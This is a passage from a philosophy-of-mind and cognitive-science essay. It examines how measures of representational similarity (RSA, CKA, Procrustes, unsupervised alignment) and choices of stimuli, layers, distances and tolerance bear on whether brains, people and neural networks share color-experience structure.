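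There is good evidence of convergence by the standard of shared neighbors, and little by isometry. Any weaker standard is easier to meet, so this alone is not a reason to choose shared neighbors. Lin and Kriegeskorte give a better reason, which is that exact distances can reflect noise and quirks of individual brains that don't matter for computation. They also note that a list of neighbors may discard too much. It probably does for experience, since the observer who sees all hues as almost equally unrelated has the same nearest neighbors for each hue as everyone else.

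Shared neighbors are more useful as a necessary condition for sameness of structure. If orange's nearest neighbor is red for one viewer and yellow for another, the viewers' rankings of the distances differ, and so do the distances. A structuralist can then conclude that their structures differ without choosing between rank order and isometry as the criterion of sameness.

### Matching categories and matching objects

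Two systems can also agree on broad categories but not on the items within them. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* tests for both kinds of agreement between people and 27 networks. The human data come from 4.7 million judgments of which of three pictured objects is the odd one out. RSA barely distinguished the main kinds of training, while alignment without labels found large differences:

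| Training | RSA correlation | Same object | Same category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with captions (best CLIP models) | about 0.5 | about 20% | about 50% |
| Images with labels (best models) | about 0.4 | about 10% | over 40% |
| Images alone | about 0.4 for most | chance | chance, about 15% |

The best models are not typical, since many other networks trained with captions or labels were also near chance when the researchers chose the alignment with the lowest GWD. When they chose the run with the highest matching rate out of 500, most of these networks matched about 10% of objects, while the best network trained on images alone matched 1.46%. But choosing this way requires knowing the correct matches, so it doesn't show that the similarity structure alone determines them.

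Most of the networks trained on images alone group objects in a human-like way. In a separate analysis of clusters, they scored about as well as networks trained with labels. They tend to put animals with animals and vehicles with vehicles, but the distances between these groups seem too different from the human ones to match each group to its human counterpart. Such a network shares human object structure if the criterion is similar grouping, but not if the criterion is alignment without labels, which fails even at the level of categories.

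### The same distances from different features

A high score doesn't show that two systems respond to the same features. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues demonstrated this in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2022). They trained a network to sort small photographs into ten classes, such as dogs, cats and ships, and measured the distances between the classes in one of its late layers. They then chose ten positions in the image, one for each class, so that the distances between positions followed the distances between classes. They marked each photograph with a single pixel at its class's position and trained another network on the marked photographs.

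This network learned to use the pixel and ignore the rest of the photograph, so it sorted marked photographs perfectly but was near chance on unmarked ones. On marked photographs, its RSA score with the normal network was about as high as the score between two normal networks. When the pixel positions did not follow the distances between classes, the network still sorted marked photographs perfectly, but the RSA score was much lower.

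The experimenters engineered this match, but they argue that a similar one can easily arise with ordinary images, because dogs resemble cats more than they resemble ships in shape, color and texture. A system that responds only to texture could therefore have nearly the same dissimilarity matrix as one that responds only to shape.

This undermines inferring a shared mechanism from a high RSA score, but it isn't obviously a problem for structuralism. Structuralists already allow different lights to cause the same experience of green in two people, so they could also allow different features to cause the same experience. The case also meets the requirement that later processes use the pattern, since the network uses it to sort the photographs. A structuralist who doesn't want to treat the two networks as alike can point out that their geometries differ on unmarked photographs, so they share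 only part of their structure.

The measures can also miss differences in how a network's units are organized. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues used an extra training objective to change this organization in networks that classify handwritten digits. RSA, CKA and Procrustes scores did not change significantly, although networks trained with and without the objective differed in how robust they were to unfamiliar inputs. All three measures compare responses across stimuli, so they ignore relations among units that leave the distances between stimuli unchanged.

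### RSA and brain measurements

Researchers can record every unit of an artificial network, but a brain scanner measures voxels, small volumes that each pool the activity of many neurons. Ramirez (2026), in *Why “Convergent Evidence” and “Representational Similarity Analysis” Fail as Methodological Principles*, argues that this makes RSA unsound as a general method. Ramirez objects that brain measurements are not random projections, so RSA's users cannot rely, as they often do, on the idea that such projections approximately preserve distances. Processing the data changes the patterns further. The strength of a response can also carry information, and different but plausible assumptions about noise can reverse a conclusion. Similar RSA results can therefore support incompatible accounts of what the neurons do. Ramirez proposes explicitly modeling how neural activity, noise and measurement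 produce the data.

Defenders of RSA agree that measured distances can mislead, and try to work out when they don't. Bossio Botero and Kriegeskorte do this in *When do measured representational distances reflect the neural representational geometry?* They assume that the weights with which voxels sample neurons are independent draws from one distribution. In addition, at least one of these must hold:

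- The weights come from a distribution with a mean of zero.
- The neurons' average activity is the same for every stimulus.
- The analyst subtracts the mean from each measured pattern.

The last condition is the one that matters in practice. Suppose a brighter patch makes all the neurons more active, while a change from red to green only changes which neurons respond. A voxel that sums their activity will exaggerate the difference in brightness relative to hue, and subtracting the mean corrects this.

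The assumption of independent weights is harder to satisfy, because neurons with similar preferences often lie close together and end up in the same voxel. In its assessment, the journal *eLife* calls the mathematics and simulations solid but asks for more simulations of what happens when the assumptions fail.

*Statistical inference on representational geometries* supports using RSA on the grounds that, if the noise is equal in every direction, the full table of distances captures the information available to any linear readout. This answers Ramirez only where researchers know the noise well enough to equalize it. The objection about response strength applies mainly to correlation distance, which discards overall strength, and much less to Euclidean distance.

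Ramirez's argument is a good reason to doubt a comparison between a brain scan and a network if the comparison doesn't include a model of the measurement. The argument matters less for comparisons between two artificial networks or between two people's similarity judgments.

### What agreement with behavior can decide

Some faults count against a measure under any theory of experience. For example, a CKA of 0.91 between two tables of random numbers is misleading.

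If Procrustes distance best predicts which networks make the same errors, that is a good reason to use it for predicting errors. Using it as the criterion of sameness for experience requires the functionalist premise that two systems have the same experiences exactly when they function alike in the relevant ways. Anyone who thinks Nonvert and Invert could behave identically and still see different colors will reject this premise. A structuralist can reject it too, because two systems can sort pictures into the same ten classes while the similarities among their experiences differ greatly.

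Functionalists also have to say which behavior is relevant. These benchmarks mostly use classification, but the evidence for color structure comes from similarity judgments. A benchmark could instead use those judgments and favor measures that rate two people's neural responses as alike when their judgments are alike. But each person's judgments form a dissimilarity matrix, so deciding whether two people's judgments are alike already requires a criterion of sameness.

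## Choosing the stimuli, the layer and the readout

RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance all start from a table with one row per stimulus, and the researcher has to choose the stimuli. A measure's invariances don't cover this choice, because they include only changes to responses already in the table. For example, rotating the responses to five colors leaves CKA unchanged, but replacing blue with pink may change it.

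A bad selection of colors can make different color spaces look identical. For example, two spaces that differ only among the blues will match perfectly on any set without blues. Apart from measurement noise, the reverse error can't happen, because spaces that match exactly will match on every selection. Real structures match only partly, so the selection can raise or lower almost any score.

### Which vowels to compare

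Measuring the effect of the selection requires a domain with a reference that doesn't depend on the systems being compared. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, used vowels. Each vowel has a position in a plane defined by its formants, the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract, which standard signal processing can recover from a recording. Khaous and Wisniewski took speech in fifteen languages, reduced all the instances of each vowel to one point, and used Spearman RSA to compare the distances between vowels in the formant plane with the distances in each of 27 representations. Eight pretrained speech and audio models had a median score of 0.90, three summaries of the sound spectrum that involve no learning had a median of 0.85, and nine networks with random weights scored 0.50.

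The claim is that pretrained models recover the arrangement of vowels better than spectral summaries do. In English, which has 28 vowel categories in this dataset, one pretrained model led one spectral summary by about 0.0545. But if two analysts each picked five of those vowels at random, the leads they reported would differ by 0.146 on average, more than two and a half times the original lead.

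| Vowels compared | Average lead | Standard deviation across selections |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.055 | 0.144 |
| 7 | 0.054 | 0.082 |
| 12 | 0.059 | 0.047 |
| 20 | 0.058 | 0.023 |
| 28 | 0.059 | – |

The number of vowels had no measurable effect on the average lead, but it did affect how misleading a single selection can be. Five vowels give only ten distances, while any two sets of 20 vowels drawn from the 28 share at least 12, so larger sets are bound to agree more. The figure of 0.146 therefore applies to small sets, like those used in experiments on five or six hues.

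Random selections might be unrealistically lopsided. When Khaous and Wisniewski kept only sets about as spread out as the vowels of real languages, the standard deviation for five vowels fell by about a fifth but was still twice the lead. Four statistics describing how well a set covers the formant plane explained only about 10% of the variation in the lead. They conclude that researchers should report the full list of categories, because no summary can replace it.

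The analyst also decides how finely to divide the categories. Merging the 28 English vowels into 12 raised every representation's score, but the six weakest gained 0.12 on average and the six strongest only 0.03. A strong model's lead over its untrained counterparts shrank from 0.317 to 0.224. In Polish, the only language where the spectral summary was ahead, a stricter rule for discarding very short vowels reduced its lead from 0.047 to 0.002.

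By comparison, the choice of measure made little difference to the overall ranking of the 27 representations. The RSA and CKA rankings had a correlation of 0.969, though much of this agreement came from the obvious gap between trained systems and controls. Without the controls, the correlation across the remaining 16 representations fell to 0.868.

The paper's title is too strong a claim about rankings, though. Rankings of those 16 representations from two random sets of five English vowels had an average correlation of only 0.31, but with sets of fourteen it was 0.84. For the same language, the correlation between RSA and Procrustes distance was 0.64. So with a moderately large set, the selection of vowels affects the ranking less than the choice of measure does, although it affects the size of a lead more. The results on selecting and merging vowels also come from English alone.

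Image networks show a similar dependence on stimuli. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) measured how the similarity between models changes from one set of images to another. Its main result is that the consistency of this similarity depends heavily on what the models were trained to do.

A structuralist could answer that the target is the whole color space and that any set of colors is only a sample of it. This works for exact sameness, but measuring a partial match would require weighting the colors, even in a table of every visible color. If two people differ only among the blues, their average mismatch depends on how much of the table is blue, and spacing the colors evenly in a screen's RGB settings gives a different share of blues than spacing them by just-noticeable steps.

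### Picking the best layer

Even for a fixed set of stimuli, a network has many geometries, because each layer transforms the responses of the one before it and so has its own dissimilarity matrix. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla (2025), in *Shared Representations in Brains and Models Reveal a Two-Route Cortical Organization*, compared the layers of vision models with brain scans of eight people viewing natural scenes. Early visual areas best matched the shallowest layers, while a region farther along, near areas that respond to bodies and movement, best matched the deepest.

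To compare a whole model with a brain region, they used the model's best-matching layer. This common practice favors models with many layers over a spectral summary, which has only one. Khaous and Wisniewski estimated that this advantage accounted for 46% of the typical margin between trained models and baselines.

They found a larger effect with simple computer-generated images, for which the correct arrangement is known exactly. These are average scores for three trained networks and for the raw pixels, which have no layers to choose from:

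| System | Best layer for each comparison | Same relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.731 | 0.605 |
| CLIP | 0.649 | 0.466 |
| DINOv2 | 0.629 | 0.448 |
| Raw pixels | 0.693 | 0.693 |

One network does better than the pixels when the best layer of each network is used, but none does when layers are compared at matched depth. Matched depth isn't obviously the fair comparison either, since different networks may carry out the same processing at different depths. But the claim that *some* layer of a network has the structure of human color space is much weaker than the claim that the network has it.

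### Choosing a distance

Even within one layer, the geometry depends on the distance measure. Suppose a layer has two units and responds to pale red with (1, 0), to vivid red with (4, 0) and to pale orange with (1, 1). By Euclidean distance, pale red is closer to pale orange (1) than to vivid red (3). Cosine distance depends only on the direction of a response, so it is zero between pale red and vivid red but greater than zero between pale red and pale orange, which reverses the order.

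*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) argues that no distance is correct for every system, and that each suits representations whose training objective fits its assumptions. This advice is useful for a network with a known objective but harder to apply to a brain.

Some researchers instead estimate the distance from the network's own activity. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) rescales the responses of language models using 100,000 internal responses to Wikipedia text, so that directions with strong activity no longer dominate. The angles between responses are systematically shifted under the ordinary inner product, but center close to 90° after rescaling. I think this is weak evidence for the new distance, because the rescaling guarantees an average near 90° for almost any responses. The new distance is also unchanged by any invertible linear map, so it has the same permissive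 invariance as CCA. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses a related correction, under which concepts that can vary independently are roughly perpendicular.

### Internal activity and elicited ratings

Researchers can also ask a language model for similarity ratings instead of measuring its internal responses. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) recommends this as a way to probe a model's representations, as psychologists do with people. *Constructive Approach to Bidirectional Influence between Qualia Structure and Language Emergence* (2024) describes GPT-4's representations of 93 colors as almost perfectly aligned with people's, although the data were ratings the model wrote.

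Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, tested how well such answers reflect internal geometry. They gave eight open language models 5,000 common nouns in two tasks. In forced choice, the model picked the two words most related to a cue from a list of 16. In free association, it produced five words of its own. Two cues counted as similar if they drew similar responses. The researchers then correlated these similarities with the cosine similarities of the models' internal responses to the same nouns:

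| Source of the similarities | Average correlation with a model's internal geometry |
|---|---|
| Internal responses of the other models | 0.74 |
| The model's own forced choices | 0.43 |
| The model's own free associations | 0.18 |

A model's answers thus predicted its internal geometry less well than the internal activity of *other* models did, though forced choice added a little information specific to the model. Free association probably did badly in part because two cues seldom shared any answers, which is a fault of the method and not a sign that the model has two conflicting structures.

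The context of the word also mattered. A language model has a separate response for each token (a word or piece of a word), and that response depends on the text before it. When the prompt focused on the noun, for example by asking what it meant, forced choices matched the internal geometry best about 30% of the way through the network. When the researchers averaged the noun's responses over 50 ordinary sentences, the best match was about 72% of the way through. The model's geometry for these words therefore depends on the layer, the prompt, the token and the distance, and none of these has a default setting.

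### Where the relevant geometry might be

Brains also have many candidate geometries, and theories of consciousness differ on which of them matters. Fleming and Shea (2024), in *Quality space computations for consciousness*, compare three kinds of theory. Localist theories place conscious experience in the activity of sensory areas, so the relevant geometry is the geometry of that activity. On "full-content" workspace and higher-order theories, a sensory state becomes conscious only when a later system, perhaps in the prefrontal cortex, represents its content again. A similarity then counts only if the later representation preserves it. On "lean" versions of these theories, the later system only selects or tags the sensory activity, so the relevant geometry is again in sensory areas.

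For color, the region that best matches people's similarity judgments seems to be a sensory area. Researchers can decode which color a person sees from both V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and V4, but only V4's geometry reflects these judgments. Fleming and Shea take this to suggest that V4 and not V1 is part of the basis of color experience. The inference is reasonable, but it relies on choosing V4 because its geometry matches the judgments, so that match can't also be independent evidence that experience and brain activity share a structure.

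Prefrontal geometry is less stable. Its dimensions can stretch or shrink depending on whether a feature matters to the current task. If that geometry fixed experience, red and orange might look more different to someone sorting by color than to the same person sorting by shape. Similarity judgments do change with attention and task, so Fleming and Shea leave open whether this prediction counts against full-content theories.

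They also distinguish two views of how similarity enters experience, which bear on the choice of stimuli. On the "instantiated relations" view, people experience only the relations among things they are currently experiencing, such as a red patch next to an orange one. A dissimilarity matrix built from colors shown one at a time would then mostly contain relations that nobody experienced. On the "whole-structure" view, which is close to the holism that many structuralists accept, a change in a distant part of the space changes what red is like. A comparison that omits the blues could then miss a difference in the experience of red.

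An experiment could in principle decide between the two views. Experimenters would alter part of an animal's sensory activity space, recreate exactly the same local pattern as before, and test whether the animal's perception changes, as the whole-structure view predicts. In related work on people, training that strengthened the connections between two places in the visual field also changed the perceived distance between untrained places. But the training may have changed the activity patterns themselves, in which case both views can explain the result.

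### Geometry that the brain uses

Paßler and Doerig narrow the candidates by requiring that a neural structure shape people's similarity judgments. A structure that could change without any effect on what people say could come apart from the quality space without anyone noticing. On these grounds they set out four criteria:

1. Sensitivity: later processing must respond to changes in the structure. The physical positions of neurons fail, because moving a neuron while keeping all its connections would change nothing downstream.
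2. Organization: small changes in the structure must make small differences later, and large changes large ones.
3. Exploitation: later processes must actually use the relations. A honeybee's dance has more waggles for more distant nectar, but bees respond to each dance separately and don't compare dances to work out how far apart two flower patches are.
4. Contextualization: the surrounding processing must determine what the dimensions stand for.

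The third criterion threatens the case for V4. Suppose the next stage takes only the strongest signal, a "winner-take-all" readout that some researchers have proposed for color. The overlap between V4's responses to red and orange would be lost, and all colors would be equally different from one another downstream, even though a researcher could still find a color ring in V4. But people do report that orange is closer to red than to blue, so some process other than a winner-take-all readout must preserve the graded similarities, whether it gets them from V4 or elsewhere.

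The fourth criterion concerns structures that have the same shape but different content. A two-dimensional space with red-green and blue-yellow axes could have the same distances as a space of emotions with axes for pleasantness and arousal. Paßler and Doerig argue that only their connections to the rest of the brain make one about color and the other about emotion. They therefore reject theories that derive the character of an experience from the geometry of one region alone. A structuralist can accept this by counting those connections as part of the structure, but a dissimilarity matrix for a single region then leaves out part of what determines the experience.

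Interventions can test whether a network uses its geometry. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Feucht and Sarfati (2026) changed the internal activity of language models and a video model. Moving the activity along the curved surface on which the normal responses lie changed the output in a correspondingly orderly way. Moving it in a straight line took it off the surface and made the output unnatural. The position of a response clearly affects what these networks output. This doesn't show that any later process compares two positions, so the networks could still be like the bees.

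### Use as a matter of degree

Anyone who proposes that only used geometry counts has to specify which use counts, and how much. The same color responses may feed one process that names colors and another that compares them. Naming might need only the strongest signal, while comparing needs the graded overlaps. If a process gives lightness a tenth of the weight it gives hue, the concept of use doesn't determine whether to say that the process uses both dimensions or that the relevant geometry has lightness shrunk by a factor of ten.

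The natural choice is the process that produces similarity judgments, since those judgments are the evidence for the quality space. But there may be several such processes, because Ennis and Zaidi's halfway settings changed with the instructions. On full-content theories, a similarity in sensory areas could also affect behavior without contributing to experience.

How a representation is used may not determine its distances at all. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, describe four neurons that together cover a ring of stimuli, each responding most to one direction and not at all to the opposite half. Take four hues, a quarter turn apart. If each neuron responds most to one of these hues, each hue activates a single neuron, and all six distances between hues are 1.41. If each neuron responds most to a direction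 halfway between two neighboring hues, each hue activates two neurons. Neighboring hues are then 1 apart and opposite hues 1.41, so the distances arrange the hues in a ring. A suitably adjusted linear readout recovers the stimulus perfectly in both cases. More generally, the two codes work equally well for every task that treats all directions around the ring alike.

A structuralist can still say that the two codes have the same structure, because the second is the first shifted by an eighth of a turn. With eight evenly spaced hues instead of four, alignment without labels would match the codes perfectly by pairing each hue with its neighbor. The codes differ only in which lights occupy corresponding places, much like two people who disagree about which light looks pure green. Using only four hues obscured this, as did matching them by label.

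The effect also shrinks quickly as the number of broadly tuned neurons grows. The cosine similarity of two stimuli can vary by up to 0.5 with four neurons but only about 0.1 with eight. But training can keep the effect large by silencing most units or making them duplicate one another. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 networks to reproduce rotated versions of one image. CKA between two networks fell steeply as the shift between their codes grew, but the shift had no clear relation to how well they did the task. Human color space is asymmetric, so tasks that treat particular hues differently could determine the shift for color.

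### How the neurons are arranged

All these geometries arrange stimuli by the responses of neurons. One can also arrange neurons by their responses to stimuli, so that two neurons are close if the same stimuli activate them. In the mouse retina this gives separate clusters, which correspond to known cell types, while in the mouse's primary visual cortex it gives a continuum.

This is the organization that Bertram and colleagues changed in their digit classifiers, where the extra training objective pushed the units into clusters, each specialized for one digit. They used a similarity score based on the Gromov-Wasserstein distance to compare the arrangements of units, and standard measures to compare the arrangements of digits:

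| Similarity to ordinary networks | Ordinary networks | Networks with clustered units |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Arrangement of units | 0.958 | 0.502 |

The clustered networks relied on pathways more specific to each digit and classified slightly fewer heavily blurred digits correctly (28% against 32%). Bertram and colleagues acknowledge that the objective also changed how sharply units were tuned and how they were connected, so the arrangement alone may not explain the difference in behavior. In recordings from the mouse retina and visual cortex, as few as 5% of the neurons could reproduce the whole population's scores on the standard measures, although such a subset can leave out most of the retina's cell types.

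A structuralist who holds that the similarities among experiences fix their character can ignore how neurons are arranged, as long as those similarities stay the same. Someone who counts only the geometry that later processes use can't dismiss the arrangement as easily. The clustered and ordinary networks have nearly the same distances between digits but use them through different pathways, and this criterion doesn't determine whether that makes their structures different.

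## Individual variation and how much difference to tolerate

If someone rates the same 93 colors on Monday and again on Tuesday, the two tables of ratings will differ. Two people's tables will usually differ more. Under an exact criterion, no two people would have the same color structure, and one person wouldn't match their own earlier ratings. So anyone who applies a criterion to data has to tolerate some difference. Allowing for measurement error is uncontroversial, since it isn't part of either structure. Whether to allow for real differences between people is a separate decision, which depends partly on how large those differences are.

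### Noise ceilings

Even a perfect model of what a group has in common won't correlate at 1 with each member's measured table. The correlation it would reach is called the noise ceiling. Since nobody has the perfect model, Nili and colleagues estimate the ceiling from both sides:

- For the upper estimate, correlate each person's table with the average of everyone's tables, then average the results. This is too high, because each person's own noise is part of the average.
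- For the lower estimate, correlate each person's table with the average of everyone *else's*. This is too low, because an average over a limited number of people is still noisy.

Suppose that half of the variance in each person's table follows a pattern common to everyone, and the other half is unrelated to anything in the other tables. Two people's tables then correlate at 0.5, and the common pattern correlates with each person's table at √0.5, or 0.71. In this idealized case, the estimates are:

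| People | Lower estimate | Upper estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| 40 | 0.70 | 0.72 |

These figures would be the same if the unshared half were all noise and everyone had exactly the same structure, or if it were all lasting differences between people and no two had the same structure. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* likewise attributes the ceiling to both noise and variation between subjects. Separating the two requires measuring each person more than once. If two tables from the same person also correlate at only 0.5, noise can explain all of the disagreement between people, but it can't if they correlate at 0.9.

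A model that reaches the ceiling may still be wrong, since reaching it only means that the data don't rule the model out. Noisier data have a lower ceiling, which is easier to reach. When the best model reaches a ceiling far below 1, Nili and colleagues recommend improving the experiment.

### Correcting the color correlations for noise

A standard formula estimates what the correlation between two tables would be without noise. It uses each table's reliability, which is the correlation between two independent measurements of the same structure. Random errors make each table more variable, but on average they don't affect how the two true structures vary together. So the correlation without noise is approximately

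*r* = *r*(observed) / √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

In Kawakita and colleagues' examples, a neurotypical and an atypical group correlated at 0.66, compared with 0.88 and 0.91 for two groups from the same population. The corrected value is

0.66 / √(0.88 × 0.91) = 0.66 / 0.895 = 0.74

If the two populations had the same structure, noise should have lowered their correlation only to about 0.895. The observed correlation was 0.74, so noise alone doesn't explain the difference. At that correlation, each structure accounts for only about 54% of the variance in the other.

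The two reliabilities come from comparing different people, so they reflect ordinary variation between samples of 128 as well as noise. That makes them suitable for testing whether the two populations differ more than two samples from the same population do. But each correlation comes from a single pair of groups, so 0.74 is a rough figure. The formula also corrects only for random errors. The two populations used different rating scales, and any effect of the scale would recur in every group from the same population, so it would count as reliable and the formula would not remove it.

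### Children and adults

Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* (2025) describes a study in which Yusuke Moriguchi and colleagues asked Japanese children aged 3 to 12, Chinese children aged 6 to 8 and Japanese adults to rate the similarity of pairs of colors, drawn from a set of nine, on a four-point scale. The task needed so little language that 3-year-olds could attempt it on a touch panel, and about half of them finished with reliable responses, according to the preprint, *Comparing color qualia structures through a novel similarity task in young children*. The structures of the ratings were very similar across ages and cultures, although children know and use color names quite differently from adults. For some pairs of colors, children's ratings became more like those of adults with age.

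That last result may be due to noise. Bosten and Franklin (2025), in *Do color similarity judgments vary with age, and do they reveal anything*, simulated children by adding errors to the ratings of randomly chosen adults. They replaced 20% of the answers with random ones for 3-year-olds, falling to 5% for 12-year-olds, and made each rating more variable at younger ages. The simulated children showed the same apparent changes with age as the real ones.

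This happens because the scale has only four points. Suppose an adult always gives a certain pair the lowest rating, 1. A child with the same structure who answers at random 20% of the time will average 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1.3, because errors can only raise the rating. So neither averaging over many children nor correcting for unreliability removes this kind of error.

The simulation shows only that noise could have produced the age differences. It doesn't undermine the study's main result, because noise would explain the differences, not the similarities. Bosten and Franklin also object more broadly that models of basic color signals early in the visual system account well for similarity ratings. The ratings therefore can't isolate whatever is specific to experience.

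### Differences between individuals

A good test for lasting differences between people is whether a person's earlier judgments predict their later ones better than other people's judgments do. In *Triadic comparisons reveal representational motifs in human color perception*, Zimnicki and Rogers (2025) collected similarity judgments among 58 colors and placed the colors in a separate three-dimensional space for each participant. Each person's space predicted that person's judgments on held-out items significantly better than other people's spaces did, and better than the standard space CIELAB. Random errors couldn't produce this advantage because they wouldn't recur in the held-out judgments, but a lasting habit in doing the task could, such as relying more on color names.

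The individual spaces also fell into two clusters, one in which the colors formed more distinct categories and another in which they varied more continuously. If that is right, an average over everyone may describe a structure that few people have.

People differ in other domains too. *Modeling, Measuring, and Mapping Individual Differences in Mental Object Representations* reports that 779 people picked the odd one out from images of objects, and that models that allowed for individual differences predicted their choices better than models that didn't.

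Averaging can make agreement look much stronger than it is between individuals. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* compared judgments of images with judgments of sentences. The tables for the two tasks correlated at 0.781 when the researchers averaged over participants first, but at only 0.161 when they compared individuals. If both tasks share one common pattern, averaging about 19 people per task would raise 0.161 to 0.781. Averaging removes both noise and individual differences, so the higher figure doesn't show that the individuals were nearly the same.

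### Differences between brains

Michael Bannert and Andreas Bartels tested whether a classifier trained only on other people's brain activity could identify the color a person was seeing. They scanned 15 adults (Dolan, 2025, *Neuroscientists can now predict what color you're seeing*). The researchers first aligned the brains using responses to a moving black-and-white checkerboard, which show how each brain maps the visual field. The participants then saw expanding rings in red, green or yellow, each at two levels of brightness. The classifier identified the color a new person was seeing with accuracy well above chance.

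This is evidence that the brain's response to color is partly the same across people, but it doesn't test whether they share a color space. The experiment used three colors, not including blue, which gives only three distances to compare. A classifier can also beat chance when people's responses differ a great deal. The classifier in this experiment succeeded partly because of where in the visual field each color evokes the strongest response. According to the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics' *The colors we perceive follow consistent brain codes in all humans*, each color has a distinct map in each brain area, and these maps are consistent across people. A structuralist about color similarity has no obvious reason to count those maps as part of the structure. Bannert says that people's experiences of color could still differ drastically.

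With richer stimuli, individual differences appear at many levels of detail. Han and Bonner (2025), in *High-dimensional structure underlying individual differences in naturalistic visual experience*, analyzed brain scans of 43 people who watched four movies. For each pair of people, they used three movies to find the dimensions along which the two brains' responses varied together, from strongest to weakest. They then measured how strongly the responses to the fourth movie varied together along each dimension.

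Han and Bonner checked whether the differences were lasting by measuring how alike each pair of people was on half of the movies and again on the other half. The two sets of measurements correlated even for dimensions beyond the hundredth. Which people were alike also depended on whether the strong or weak dimensions were compared. Pairs with more similar responses tended to describe the movies more similarly afterward. In higher visual areas, this held for dimensions 11 to 100 even after Han and Bonner controlled for simpler similarities between the brains. Recall depends on memory and interpretation as well as on what people saw, so the link isn't specific to visual experience.

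*Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* reports that, after alignment, people encode natural scenes along the same large set of dimensions. Some pairs of people can still agree more closely than others along these dimensions, so both results can be true. These findings are a problem for a tolerance set on a single score such as CKA, which gives most weight to the strongest dimensions. Two brains could easily pass while differing along all the weaker ones.

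### Using human variation as the threshold

Since people differ, one could count a machine's structure as close enough to ours if it differs from people's structures no more than those differ from one another. This avoids choosing an arbitrary tolerance, and researchers already do something similar. *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* correlates each participant's table with the average of the other participants' tables, and uses the result as the level of agreement one could reasonably expect from a model.

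The lower noise ceiling measures how closely each person matches the average of the others, not how much people differ from one another. In the idealized example with ten people, a person's table correlates at 0.67 with the average of the other nine but at only 0.5 with any one of them. An eleventh person's table, treated as a model of the first ten, would correlate with each of them at 0.5 and fail to reach the ceiling. The lower noise ceiling is therefore a standard for a model of the consensus.

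The threshold of 0.5 has the opposite problem. A machine whose table is exactly the common pattern would correlate with each person at 0.71, so it would be closer to each person than people are to one another, although it might match no individual. A language model trained on text by millions of people might come close to having such a table. A second machine could combine the common pattern with an equally large deviation that no human has, such as treating dark greens as close to pink. It would correlate with each person at 0.5 and just pass, because the threshold limits how much the machine differs from people but not how it differs. A stricter test would add the machine to the human sample and check whether it stands out as a kind of participant not found among the humans.

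The result also depends on which people set the threshold. In *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, the ratings of neurotypical and color-atypical people correlated less with each other (0.57) than with GPT-4's (0.77 and 0.67, respectively). If both groups count, GPT-4 passes on correlation but fails on the matching rate without labels, which was lower between GPT-4 and the atypical group than between the two human groups. If only people with typical vision count, the threshold is much higher, since two groups of neurotypical people correlated at 0.88. GPT-4 would probably fail, although the figures aren't strictly comparable, because 0.88 is a Pearson correlation between fitted distances and GPT-4's figure is a Spearman correlation between ratings.

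The most basic objection is that humans may differ in experience. Someone who can't tell red from green surely has different color experiences from someone who can. A machine that differs from us no more than these two people differ from each other could also have different experiences, if it has any. Meeting the threshold therefore can't establish that a machine's experiences are the same as a person's. It supports only the weaker claim that differences in structure give us no more reason to distinguish the machine from a person than to distinguish two people. We also have other reasons to expect two people to be alike, such as their shared biology, and meeting the threshold doesn't give us those reasons for a machine.

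### A chain of observers

Any tolerance above zero faces a logical problem. Identity is transitive, so if your red is the same as mine and mine is the same as Locke's, yours is the same as Locke's. Being close enough isn't transitive, because small differences can add up to more than the tolerance.

The first of eleven imaginary observers represents red, yellow, green and blue as evenly spaced points on a circle with a radius of 1, and the difference between two colors is the straight-line distance between their points. Each later observer has the same arrangement, except that the axis from red to green is shorter than the previous observer's by a tenth of its original length. The difference between red and green is then 2 for the first observer, 1.8 for the second, and so on down to 0 for the eleventh, who can't tell them apart. No difference between two colors changes by more than 0.2 from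 one observer to the next.

Suppose we tolerate a change of up to 0.25 in any difference. Each observer then has the same structure as the next, but the first and third don't, since they differ by 0.4. If being within the tolerance were *sufficient* for having the same experience, the first would have the same experience as the second, the second the same as the third, and so on. By transitivity, the first and eleventh would have the same color experience, which is absurd. A smaller tolerance doesn't help, because we can add more observers in between. Real chains like this may exist, since red-green deficiency varies in degree.

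A tolerance can still be part of a *necessary* condition, such as "people with the same experience have structures within 0.25 of each other." That condition allows people with different experiences to be within 0.25 as well.

Adapting Austen Clark's rule for when two stimuli count as the same quality could restore transitivity, but with enough observers in between, the adapted rule would demand exact sameness. Under this rule, two observers have the same structure only if they are within the tolerance of exactly the same observers. The first of the eleven observers is within the tolerance of itself and the second, while the second is within the tolerance of itself, the first and the third. No two of the eleven have the same list, so all of them count as different.

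The exact standards are all transitive, but they divide the chain in different places. By isometry, all eleven observers have different structures. By rank order, the first observer differs from the second, because red and green are no longer as far apart as blue and yellow. The second to fifth share a rank order, as do the sixth to tenth, for whom red is closer to green than to yellow. If we fill in the hues between the four, topology separates only the last observer, whose ring has collapsed into a line. That last step is no larger than the earlier ones, so it is hard to believe that the character of color experience changes only there.

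### Degrees of similarity or an exact boundary

A structuralist can respond that the more alike two structures are, the more alike the experiences are. Neighbors in the chain would then have very similar color experiences, while people at opposite ends would have very different ones. This view needs no threshold and makes holism easier to accept. A person with red-green deficiency would still experience blue differently from other people, but perhaps only slightly.

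*Principal bundle geometry of qualia* predicts that the learned parts of the structure are idiosyncratic, so it proposes measuring how similar they are between individuals instead of trying to prove them equivalent.

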